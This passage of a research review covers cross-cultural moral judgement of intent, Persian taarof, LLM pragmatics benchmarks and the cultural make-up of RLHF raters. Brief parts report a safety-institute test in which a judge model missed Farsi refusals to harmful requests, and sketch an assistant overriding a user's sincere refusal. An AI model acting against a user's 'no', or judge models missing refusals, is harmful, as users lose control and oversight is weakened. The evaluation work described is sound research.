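Gossip also shows people thinking about other people's minds. Mayer describes Niko Besnier's research on Nukulaelae, an island in Tuvalu, where gossipers attribute disreputable emotions to people who are not there. The speaker tells the story so that a listener names the emotion. This may spread the responsibility, since no single person has made the accusation. Duranti has suggested that the opacity doctrine serves a similar purpose, because someone who publicly states another person's thoughts may have to answer for it.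 Mayer's interviews fit this explanation, since the few Samoans who told him they sometimes guess at other people's thoughts chose harmless examples.

These observations support the claim that people infer intentions but avoid stating them. They are weaker evidence that people think it improper to guess at all, because someone who guesses privately may be as silent as someone who refuses to guess. Fijian villagers do describe thoughts as a person's private business, but stating this rule doesn't show how well people follow it. Barrett and Saxe add that a rule against guessing implies that guessing comes naturally and takes effort to suppress.

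The rule may also depend on rank. The anthropologist Elinor Ochs, whose work Mayer draws on, found that Samoan caregivers seldom tried to guess what a small child's unclear words meant, but that people of lower rank had to work out what a superior meant by an order. If Samoans treated a household robot as a junior member of the family, they might expect it to work out what they meant without asking, but object if it offered opinions about their motives.

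### How much intent mattered in ten societies

The claim that people give intentions less weight is about judgement, not ability or manners, so researchers can test it by describing a wrong and varying whether the wrongdoer meant it. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports this kind of test with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, including the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

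Each participant heard four short stories, each about a different wrong: hitting someone, poisoning a well, stealing a bag and eating a forbidden food. In one story the person acted deliberately, and in another by accident, for instance by mistaking someone else's bag for his own. The other two left out whether he meant to do it, but included either a reason for him to do it or a reason not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

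On average, intent multiplied the odds of a rating one step more severe by about five. The researchers also counted a reason to act as intent, because it had a similar effect. The effect of intent was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It was not statistically significant overall in Yasawa or among the Himba, herders in Namibia.

The effect of intent also varied with the type of wrong. Intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft and seven for poisoning, but only 1.5 for eating forbidden food, which fell just short of statistical significance. Societies differed most over theft and hardly at all over food. For theft and poisoning, intent mattered a lot in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but little or not at all in Yasawa or among the Himba and the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

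In a second set of stories, a man had various excuses for hitting someone. People in almost every society, including Yasawa, were much more lenient if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes, such as thinking that a playful fight was real, were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but made no difference in Yasawa. No society excused a man because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them.

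Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for acting play some part in moral judgement everywhere, but that this part varies between societies. The Yasawan results also suggest that people who doubt that anyone can know another's mind might well accept excuses that onlookers can check, such as an attack or a fire, and reject those they can't, such as a mistaken belief. The study did not test this explanation.

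### Sperber's objections

Sperber (2016) argued in the blog post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* that these comparisons show very little. He doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in ten languages, so he saw no basis for comparing the numbers. He also noticed that the Yasawans judged every act about equally mildly, whether it was theft, poisoning or eating a forbidden meal. Perhaps they pointed to the middle of the scale because they thought it was the proper way to answer, not because they thought intent was irrelevant.

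The stories may also have been unrealistic. The theft took place between strangers, but nearly everyone in a Yasawan village knows everyone else. Sperber cited other researchers' observation that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. They may therefore have judged the theft mildly because the victim was a stranger.

Clark Barrett, the study's lead author, replied in the comments that the team wanted to document variation before explaining it. Experienced ethnographers had helped design the stories and checked the translations. Ratings of badness, punishment and reputation generally rose and fell together, as they should if people were making moral judgements. He accepted that some or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people understood the stories.

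The three ratings, which generally agreed elsewhere, seem to have diverged in Yasawa. Mercier (2016), in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, found in the supplementary data that Yasawans tended to rate intentional wrongs as worse and more deserving of punishment, but expected a person's reputation to suffer more when the act was less intentional. Averaging the three ratings would have partly cancelled these opposite effects.

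Sperber proposed that anthropologists should first study how people in each society judge accidents and intentions, using experiments adapted to local life, and only then compare societies. Research in Madagascar shows the value of this approach. Malagasy people distinguish clearly between accidents and deliberate acts when someone kills a neighbour's chicken or breaks a bucket. But Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that they expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch argue that people understand the role of intent even in cases of incest, but are also thinking about a separate and more troubling threat to society.

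### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

*Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) reports a return to Yasawa with a better test, which added failed attempts, in which someone means harm but causes none. Someone who cares mainly about intent should judge a failed attempt more harshly than an accident, while someone who cares mainly about results should do the opposite.

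The researchers compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India, and 561 Canadians and Americans. Yasawans and Indo-Fijians both highly value family and community, but Indo-Fijians have no rule against discussing other people's minds. The table shows how bad each group rated a deliberate act compared with an accident, on a five-point scale.

| Compared with an accident | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
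|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.20 better | 0.85 worse | 0.50 worse |
| Deliberate harm | 0.29 worse | 1.36 worse | 0.66 worse |
| No violation | 0.81 better | 1.13 better | 0.78 better |

Yasawans' answers varied from case to case, which weakens Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale. They gave some weight to intent, since they judged deliberate harm to be worse than an accident, but more weight to the result. They judged failed attempts less harshly than accidents, but the difference was small and, for punishment, only borderline significant.

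The Indo-Fijian results suggest that a strong sense of community is not enough to make people focus on outcomes. However, Indo-Fijians on average rated the accidents' effect on the victim as slightly positive, so they may have understood those stories differently. If they thought no harm had been done, their leniency towards accidents is weaker evidence of the weight they give to intent.

Yasawans may also have understood the accidents differently. They rated them as neither accidental nor deliberate, and more than a point less accidental than either other group did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may be reluctant to believe in pure accidents, and point out that villagers sometimes attribute illness and death to sorcery. Yasawans may therefore have judged accidents harshly partly because they suspected the accidents were intended. But this cannot explain the whole pattern,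 because Yasawans rated failed attempts as more deliberate than accidents and still judged the failed attempts less harshly.

In a second experiment, McNamara and colleagues tried to change how much people thought about minds. Before judging a story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would and would not want from them. They also said whether God would reward or punish these. (Yasawans answered some of the questions about ancestor spirits instead, which made no detectable difference.)

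After thinking about thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than after thinking about actions, and almost one point more deserving of punishment. They now wanted more punishment for failed attempts than for accidents. Their ratings of accidents hardly changed, and the Canadians showed no clear shift.

A few minutes of listing thoughts could not have taught anyone to understand intentions, so the experiment is good evidence that Yasawans already can. It also suggests that they give intentions less weight partly because they think about them less. But listing thoughts that God punishes might also have reminded people that bad thoughts deserve punishment, which would change their moral standard and not just their attention. A prompt that asked what an ordinary neighbour was thinking, without mentioning punishment, would help distinguish these explanations.

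McNamara and colleagues speculate that the doctrine helps islanders live together. People who cannot easily move away from a quarrel have good reason to avoid arguments about motives that nobody can prove. The researchers' experiments do not test this idea.

### Kinship and the purpose of a judgement

Kinship might explain some of the differences between societies. Barrett and Saxe report that Curtin and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data from the ten societies and found that people excused accidents and mistakes less where kinship ties were tighter. A correlation across ten societies is weak evidence about causes, particularly since societies with looser kinship may also have more schooling and formal courts.

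Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographic records of 146 societies for strict liability rules, which impose the same penalty whether or not a person meant the harm. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 had such a rule, usually for killings. Barrett and Saxe reply that a rule about killings does not describe a society's whole morality. Americans have strict liability too. They tend to ignore intent when judging speeding, for example, and to hold a company responsible for accidents that nobody in it could have foreseen.

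One view is that the weight people give to intent depends mainly on context, including who acted, what they did and why others are judging it. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts order compensation to restore peace, often without asking whether a first offender meant any harm. They pass serious or repeated cases to formal courts, which do consider intent. American courts similarly distinguish between damages that compensate a victim and damages that punish. A machine that learned values by asking people only "Should he pay?" could therefore mistake a wish to repair a relationship for blame.

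The 2016 data support a moderate version of this argument. In the statistical model, the effect of intent varied about as much between types of wrong (variance 0.25) as between societies (0.26). Barrett and Saxe also cite a larger variance, 0.64, for the combination of society and type of wrong. This does not show that context outweighs culture, because it measures how severely each society judges each wrong rather than how much intent matters. A system would need information about both the society a judgement came from and the type of wrong it concerned.

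### How a machine could mistake anger about an outcome for a belief about intent

Suppose a system learns from what villagers say when someone damages a neighbour's fishing net. In this invented example, 10% of such damage is deliberate, and everyone in the village knows which cases those are. The system lacks this information and estimates it from how harshly people judge the culprit.

Its designers assumed that intent always counts. In their model, villagers who believe the damage was deliberate judge it harshly 90% of the time, and those who believe it was an accident do so 20% of the time, so a harsh verdict is 4.5 times as likely in the first case. The starting odds that the damage was deliberate are 1 to 9. One harsh verdict raises them to 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33%. Three independent harsh verdicts raise them to 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 to 9, or about 10 to 1.

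Now suppose the villagers care only about the net, and judge its loss harshly 90% of the time whether or not anyone meant it. Their verdicts then carry no information about intent, so the probability should stay at 10%. The table also includes a village where intent counts a little, as it seemed to in Yasawa.

| How often villagers judge accidents harshly | Correct probability after one harsh verdict | After three |
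|---|---|---|
| 20% (what the system assumes) | 33% | 91% |
| 70% (intent counts a little) | 12.5% | 19% |
| 90% (only the outcome counts) | 10% | 10% |

In the last two villages, the system would still give a 91% probability that the villagers thought their neighbour had damaged the net on purpose, when they were probably just upset about the net. More verdicts would only raise that probability.

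Failed attempts could mislead the system in the opposite direction. Suppose a man tries to cut the net but his knife slips, and a villager shrugs because no harm was done. If the system assumes that people shrug 10% of the time when they believe someone meant harm and 80% of the time when they don't, the shrug lowers its estimate that the villager believes the man meant harm from 50% to 11%. The system would probably overlook a grudge that the villager knew about.

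Telling the system that the damage was accidental would not solve the problem, because it could still infer the wrong reward function. Suppose it assumes that people rate a harm one-fifth as severely when it is accidental. If a villager who considers only the outcome rates an accidental tear at 4, the system infers that the net is worth 20 to him. It would then value nets five times too highly, and might keep a boat ashore on a good fishing day to protect them.

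All of these errors depend on people giving intentions less weight, so they could occur even in a village where everyone guessed motives accurately and discussed them freely. If villagers are also suspicious of supposed accidents, as Yasawans seemed to be, a harsh verdict is some evidence that they think the act was intended, though weaker evidence than the system assumes. Designers could separate the verdict from the belief about intent by asking how bad the act was and, in another question, whether the person meant it. McNamara and colleagues got answers to both questions in Yasawa, but they asked about characters in stories, and villagers might be less willing to answer about a neighbour.

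If people refused to say what someone else intended, a system learning from them could mistake their refusal for ignorance. It might take "only she knows" to mean that the speaker thinks malice and accident equally likely, or conclude from transcripts of Ku Waru disputes that nobody had an opinion about motives. These readings would be wrong if people infer intentions but do not state them, though treating the answer as ignorance would be right if people could not infer intentions at all.

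How a robot should behave depends on whether people object to guessing what others intend or only to saying the guess aloud. If a guest keeps glancing at the door, for example, the robot could fetch her coat without saying that she wants to leave. That would be acceptable if people object only to saying the guess aloud, but if they think it improper even to guess, fetching the coat may be as unwelcome as saying she wants to leave.

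If people really could not infer intentions or beliefs, this would matter most when they needed to correct a robot. If a woman moves her keys out of a drawer while the robot is in another room, and it later goes to that drawer to get them, designers would normally expect her to realise that it missed the move. If she could not, she might think that it was disobeying her or had broken down. The Samoan results are a reason to check how young children respond to such mistakes, but the evidence from gossip, deceit and the Fijian experiments gives little reason to expect the problem in adults.

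## Persian ritual politeness and language models

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may refuse the fare and say, "Be my guest this time." *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this exchange to show how easily an outsider can misread an offer. A visitor might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian passenger would take the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. In the Pacific communities that avoid speaking of other people's intentions, a listener may hear too little about what someone wants. The taxi driver does talk about his own wishes, but his words suggest that he doesn't want to be paid when in fact he does.

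Iranians call this ritual politeness taarof. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof*, people use it to raise the other person's status and lower their own. They do this through word choice, saying that they "offer" something to the other person but that the other person "does a kindness" by giving something to them. They also do it through gestures, such as letting someone else go through a door first. Taarof includes making extravagant offers and refusing offers, and a host may tell a guest who declines, "please don't do taarof." Even Iranians often find it hard to tell a genuine offer from a ritual one, and young people complain about the custom while still practising it.

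Koutlaki (2002), in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, studied recorded conversations and connected these exchanges with pride and honour, two sides of a person's public standing. The driver's offer can therefore be worth making even if both people expect the passenger to pay.

### From words to meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation normally expect each other to cooperate by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by giving as much information as the occasion requires. If a driver says that some of his passengers paid, a listener infers that not all of them did, because a cooperative driver who knew that all had paid would have said so. Critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that speakers often have goals other than exchanging information efficiently, such as courtesy.

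In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed Grice's idea mathematically in the rational speech act model. Below, u is what someone says and m is what they might mean.

- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is literally true under m, and 0 otherwise
- Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

The model has the same structure as the grid game. The speaker, like the pedagogic human, prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the intended meaning. The pragmatic listener, like the pedagogic robot, uses that preference to infer what the speaker meant. The number α plays the same role for words as β does for actions.

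Suppose it is equally likely that all the passengers paid and that only some did, α is 1, and neither word takes any effort to say. "Some paid" is literally true either way, so a literal listener who hears it still thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone paid. A driver whose passengers all paid would say "some" only one time in three, because "all" is more informative. If only some paid, he would always say "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" is therefore 75% confident that not everyone paid.

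The formula's cost term can represent manners. Suppose a passenger asks whether she should pay, and the driver can say "yes" or "no". Assume that a literal listener who hears "yes" is certain that he wants the money, while one who hears "no" still sees a 5% chance that he does, to allow for slips of the tongue. If asking for money doesn't embarrass the driver, then under the formula a driver who wants the fare says "no" only about 5% of the time. If asking causes him 4.4 units of embarrassment, he says "no" about 80% of the time.

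Now suppose 90% of drivers want the fare, and the other 10% really mean to give the ride away and always say "no". The probability that a driver who says "no" wants the fare depends on how common the passenger thinks ritual refusals are:

- If she thinks that drivers who want the fare refuse it 5% of the time: (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 31%
- If she thinks that they refuse it 80% of the time: (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) = 88%

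The driver says the same word in both cases, and both passengers start with the same beliefs about how many drivers want money. Yet one passenger concludes that the ride is probably free, and the other that it probably isn't. A payment app that interpreted drivers as the first passenger does would wrongly learn that polite drivers like to work for free.

Insisting gives the second passenger more evidence about what the driver wants. Suppose half of the drivers who want the fare refuse a second time, and one in ten of those refuse a third time, while drivers who mean the gift keep refusing. The probability she assigns to his wanting the fare falls from 88% to 78% after a second "no", and to 26% after a third. A passenger who takes the first refusal literally and leaves doesn't get this evidence.

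### Whether listeners everywhere expect informative speakers

Taarof might be a special ritual within a conversation that otherwise follows Grice's rules. *The universality of conversational postulates* (Keenan, 1976) describes a broader departure from those rules in Madagascar. If someone asks a villager where his mother is, he may answer that she is either in the house or at the market. A listener following Grice's rules would expect him to be informative, and so would infer that he doesn't know which. Malagasy listeners would not normally draw that conclusion, because people there often keep information to themselves. News is scarce in a small village, so having some brings prestige. A speaker who makes a definite claim may also be blamed if it causes trouble.

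A machine could make the same kind of mistake here as with the driver. Suppose 80% of the people it asks know the answer, and those who don't are always vague. If the machine assumes that people who know are vague 5% of the time, it will put the chance that someone who gives a vague answer knows at 17%. If they are actually vague 60% of the time, the correct figure is 71%. The machine would stop asking someone who could probably have helped.

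Keenan, now known as Elinor Ochs, still thought Grice's analysis was a useful starting point for comparing societies. Senft (2008) was more critical. After 15 months of fieldwork on the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea, he found Grice's maxims, or rules, of Quality (being truthful) and Manner (being clear) more or less irrelevant there. He also objected that the maxims are vague enough to fit almost any behaviour. The rational speech act model partly addresses this objection, since researchers have to commit to numbers for speaking effort and prior beliefs before checking the predictions. But if they adjust the effort values after seeing what people said, they can make the model fit almost anything.

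Listeners may also differ in how readily they consider what a speaker can see. *The Effect of Culture on Perspective Taking* (Wu and Keysar, 2007) tested this with a communication game. According to Live Science's *Study*, two blocks lay on a table, and a piece of cardboard hid one of them from a "director" on the other side. The director asked the participant to move a block. He could see only one, so anyone who considered his view could tell which block he meant. Most of the 20 American participants were unsure, while most of the 20 Chinese participants knew.

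Later work makes a fixed difference between nationalities less likely. *How culture influences perspective taking* (Wu, Barr and colleagues, 2013) found that in the first moments of listening, Chinese participants' own view interfered as much as Americans' did. The two groups differed in how well they corrected for it afterwards. *Cultural effect on perspective taking in Chinese-English bilinguals* (2012) found that the same people made more mistakes after reminders of Western culture than after reminders of Chinese culture. *Perspective taking across cultures* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) found similar biases in British and Taiwanese adults.

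A robot acting as the director could still draw a wrong conclusion from such mistakes. If the robot asked for "the block" and a person moved the one it couldn't see, it might record a preference for that block, when she had only forgotten that the cardboard hid it from the robot. To avoid this, the robot would need to know what each person can see, which is more useful here than knowing her nationality.

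### How language models handled taarof in 2025

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role-play scenarios, from descriptions of taarof in academic and cultural sources. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. About 70% call for taarof, such as one in which the model plays an employee who should at first decline the boss's offer of coffee. In the other 30%, taarof would be out of place. For example, if an employee brings a traditional tea from his own culture to a meeting, a chief executive who declines it could seem disrespectful.

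The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour, and its judgements agreed with human ones in 94% of a sample of 50. Three groups of 11 people also answered 30 of the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of suitable replies.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
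|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| The five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with Persian customs. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met the expectation when taarof was called for. Typical failures were accepting an offer at once or thanking someone for a compliment without playing it down.

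Models scored much higher where taarof was expected when the scenarios were written in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude gained 25.2 points. The English versions had already mentioned Iran, and removing the mention made little difference to these three models. Much of the relevant knowledge was evidently present in the models but did not shape their responses when the conversation was in English.

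Some replies followed taarof for the wrong reasons. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food was inappropriate "especially given our genders". A score based only on behaviour would mark such a refusal correct even if it came from a stereotype. GPT-4o met taarof expectations in 43.6% of scenarios when the other speaker was a woman and 30.9% when the other speaker was a man.

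Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 the custom. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised its score on taarof scenarios from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training it to imitate good replies gave 59.0%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, worked best and gave 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The model's score on scenarios without taarof also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4% (two more of the 27 scenarios), so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. However, the test scenarios drew on the same list of customs as the training ones, and GPT-4 both helped write the training examples and judged the results. The model may do less well with kinds of taarof that the list omits.

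A more basic limitation for value learning is that the benchmark mostly measures whether a model behaves politely itself. The model has to begin the ritual in 43.9% of the taarof scenarios and return it in 30.6%. It has to recognise a ritual offer and respond suitably in only 25.5%. A model that politely declines the boss's coffee may still be unable to tell whether a guest who declines coffee would like some.

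### Newer models and other languages

All five models date from 2024, so these scores may not describe current systems. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on the 2025 result on taarof. More recent tests of related abilities suggest that the best models have become much better at indirect speech, at least in widely used languages.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on indirect requests, irony, jokes and similar material in English and Mandarin Chinese. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash understood between 93% and 100% of the indirect speech in both languages. The researchers also used longer dialogues from an American and a Chinese television comedy, and compared the models with ten native speakers of each language. On humour, irony and remarks that break Grice's rules, Gemini scored above the native speakers' average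 in five of six comparisons and one point below it in the sixth.

Small models were far less consistent across languages. Llama 3.2 3B correctly interpreted 88% of the indirect speech in English but only 37% in Chinese, so a small model's good average in English is weak evidence of how well it will do in another language. When models got an item wrong, they most often chose the literal reading, as the visitor in the taxi did, and on the television dialogues they did this more often than people.

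Japanese business talk presents a similar problem. *Ebisu* (2026) includes a task in which models sort companies' answers to 94 investor questions by how firmly the company agrees or refuses. "We will consider it" can be a mild promise or a polite refusal. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) shows how much the test designer's instructions matter. One version tells the model to count the phrase as a mild commitment because of its literal words, while another tells it to consider whether the company is politely avoiding the request. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) tests models on indirect refusals in everyday Japanese, and *VakyArth* (2026) tests them on indirect meaning in Indian languages.

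An AI system can miss another AI system's polite refusal. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes. The institutes gave harmful requests to two older open models in ten languages and had a third model judge the replies. In English, refusals typically began with a plain statement that the model could not help. In Farsi, the Persian of Iran, they often began with an explanation, and some offered a harmless alternative without ever saying no. The judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the beginning. Only one person checked the Farsi replies, so the finding is preliminary, but we would expect this mistake from a judge that learned from English what a refusal looks like.

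### Which people the models resemble

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), an early study, looked for a general pattern behind such failures. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers matters such as religion, trust and politics, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Using survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, they calculated how closely GPT's answers resembled the average human answers in each nation. They then compared this resemblance with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations.

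GPT resembled people less the further their culture was from that of the United States (a correlation of −0.70). Resemblance rose with a nation's level of development (0.85) and with internet access (0.69). These factors are correlated, so it is hard to say whether culture, wealth or the amount of online text explains the pattern. The study measured opinions, and a model whose answers differ from a nation's opinions could still interpret its manners correctly.

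Later models show a less uniform pattern. In Cao and colleagues' test, models from Chinese and American developers scored about the same in English (67% and 66%), but the Chinese developers' models scored much higher in Chinese (71% and 56%). The test included only four models of each kind, from a few families, so other differences between the developers could explain the gap.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) examined what models assume about a user who gives no hint of where she lives. Many models declined to guess. The most common guess was the United States, which one Chinese model, Qwen 32B, chose 94% of the time. Yet the models preferred metric units, which Americans seldom use. A single measure of cultural distance from the United States would miss this mixture. Neither study repeats the original survey, so the correlation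 of −0.70 remains a result about an early model, and the newer findings cannot show how much it has changed.

### Whether models can learn such customs from text

One could reply that taarof needs no special theory. Novels, films, etiquette guides and online complaints describe it at length, so a model trained on enough Persian text should learn it. The gains from prompting in Persian support this view, as do the Farsi refusals, whose indirectness may come from Persian training text.

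Further training on Persian text does not always help, however. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven small models on pairs of statements about Iranian customs. One statement in each pair described proper behaviour, such as standing up when elders arrive, and the other described a violation, such as staying seated for comfort. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the proper statements and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, a version of it with further training on Persian text, accepted 91% but rejected only 30%. Average accuracy fell from 68% to about 60% because the further training had made the model more likely to accept any statement that sounded Persian. All seven models also did worse at applying customs to a situation than at recalling facts about Iranian culture (55% against 77% on average).

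These models had at most 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, so the largest current systems may not share the weakness. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models between identifying a user's country and applying its conventions. They gave models conversations containing hints that the user was from one of ten countries, including Iran, and then asked for a measurement or a price. After two hints, the models could identify the country almost perfectly, but they used its units much less reliably. The larger models nearly closed the gap when the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering.

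Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is easier than interpreting a refusal, because everyone in a country uses the same units and the right answer is public. Text about taarof often leaves out the most important fact, which is what the speaker wanted. A novel may include the fact that a driver who refused payment was hoping for it, but a chat log ends with "no, thank you". A system trained on many such logs could learn to produce perfect refusals without learning which of them were sincere. Designers could check by asking Iranian volunteers to state privately what they want and then respond to an offer as they normally would, and testing whether the model can infer the private answer.

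### The mistake of assuming taarof

A designer who has learned about taarof might tell an assistant to discount every Iranian user's first refusal. The assistant could then overrule a sincere refusal because of where the user comes from. Suppose it offers to book a taxi home, 60% of users want one, and everyone who doesn't want one says no. If the assistant assumes that users who want a taxi refuse it 80% of the time, it will calculate a 55% chance that a user who says no wants one, and it might book the taxi. For a user who would refuse a taxi she wanted only 5% of the time, the correct figure is 7%.

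Many refusals are probably sincere. Gocheleishvili (2024), in *Traveling in Iran, the Taãrof*, describes the custom as governing behaviour between people who do not know each other well, so it may matter less to someone who has used the same assistant for months. Some users may not extend it to a machine at all. Heritage speakers in the 2025 study, who had a family connection to the language, followed the expected pattern in only 60% of taarof scenarios, and even native speakers did not follow it in almost one in five. An Iranian name or a message in Persian is some evidence that a refusal may be ritual, but not nearly enough to be sure.

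Insistence can also offend. In one scenario, a host urges a guest to try some chocolate and says she won't take no for an answer. A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" An assistant could reasonably offer a cup of tea twice, since a second offer does little harm and the answer may show whether the first refusal was sincere. It should accept the first refusal when it asks to share someone's medical records or spend their money, because acting against a sincere "no" would do far more harm than taking a ritual "no" literally.

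Asking the user whether she is just being polite may not help, since a polite person might say no to that too. Sadr and colleagues recommend letting people control how a system adapts to them instead of having it guess from their background. A user could then tell the assistant once, when she isn't turning anything down, whether to take her first answer as final.

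## Preference ratings collected from users in many countries

Someone who refuses tea out of politeness may, for the same reason, give a chatbot's poor answer four stars out of five. Developers train assistants partly on such ratings, so rating habits can affect what an assistant learns.

### From ratings to an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers first train a pre-trained model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then score answers the model writes itself and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users.

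People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate any answer. Typically, a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. Developers then fit the reward model so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the choice rule for two options.

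The standard procedure assumes that all raters share the same values and the same choice consistency, β, which it sets to 1. The reward model usually receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater. If a rater in Manila and a rater in Ohio disagree, the procedure treats their disagreement as if one person had chosen differently on two occasions.

### Who rates the answers

Unlike the participants in most psychology experiments, the raters have often not been mostly Western. The labellers for an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American, although 30% were Filipino. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, reports that 22% of the labellers who answered a survey were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Only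 17% were American, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors and the survey was voluntary, so 22% is at most nine people.

Labellers' nationality does not determine whose values their labels express. The InstructGPT labellers received detailed instructions for judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and could discuss the work in a shared chat room. A Bangladeshi labeller who followed the instructions carefully would have recorded OpenAI's idea of a good answer along with her own.

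More recent reports describe a varied workforce. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenyan workers still do much of the underpaid work of training AI. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes data workers in the United States. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who train systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini also include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Nationality figures like those for InstructGPT do not appear to be public for current assistants.

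Ordinary users also give feedback through ChatGPT, where OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and shows some users two answers side by side. These users come from many countries, but those who rate answers may differ from other users.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded who gave each rating in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform. The sample included two groups of about 300 people, one from the United Kingdom and one from the United States, chosen to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. It also included 33 smaller national groups. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

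The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about personal values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good. They collected 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations.

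The models' ranking varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, one Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since the ranking also changed a lot between random samples of 100 participants. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a model may also have ranked low in a region because people there asked about subjects it handles poorly.

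People within a country disagreed considerably. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three randomly chosen others. If participants had no preference, it would be 25%. People also disagreed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists. A reward model fitted to all Americans would therefore often be wrong about what individual Americans prefer.

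In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the PRISM ratings to find out what people rewarded. Features such as length, formatting and refusal phrases, which the original survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the researchers' measures of the qualities it had asked about. Participants differed in how much weight they gave to length, and these differences were stable. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments rewarded length less. But most participants had held only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes well. Information about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

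### Community Alignment

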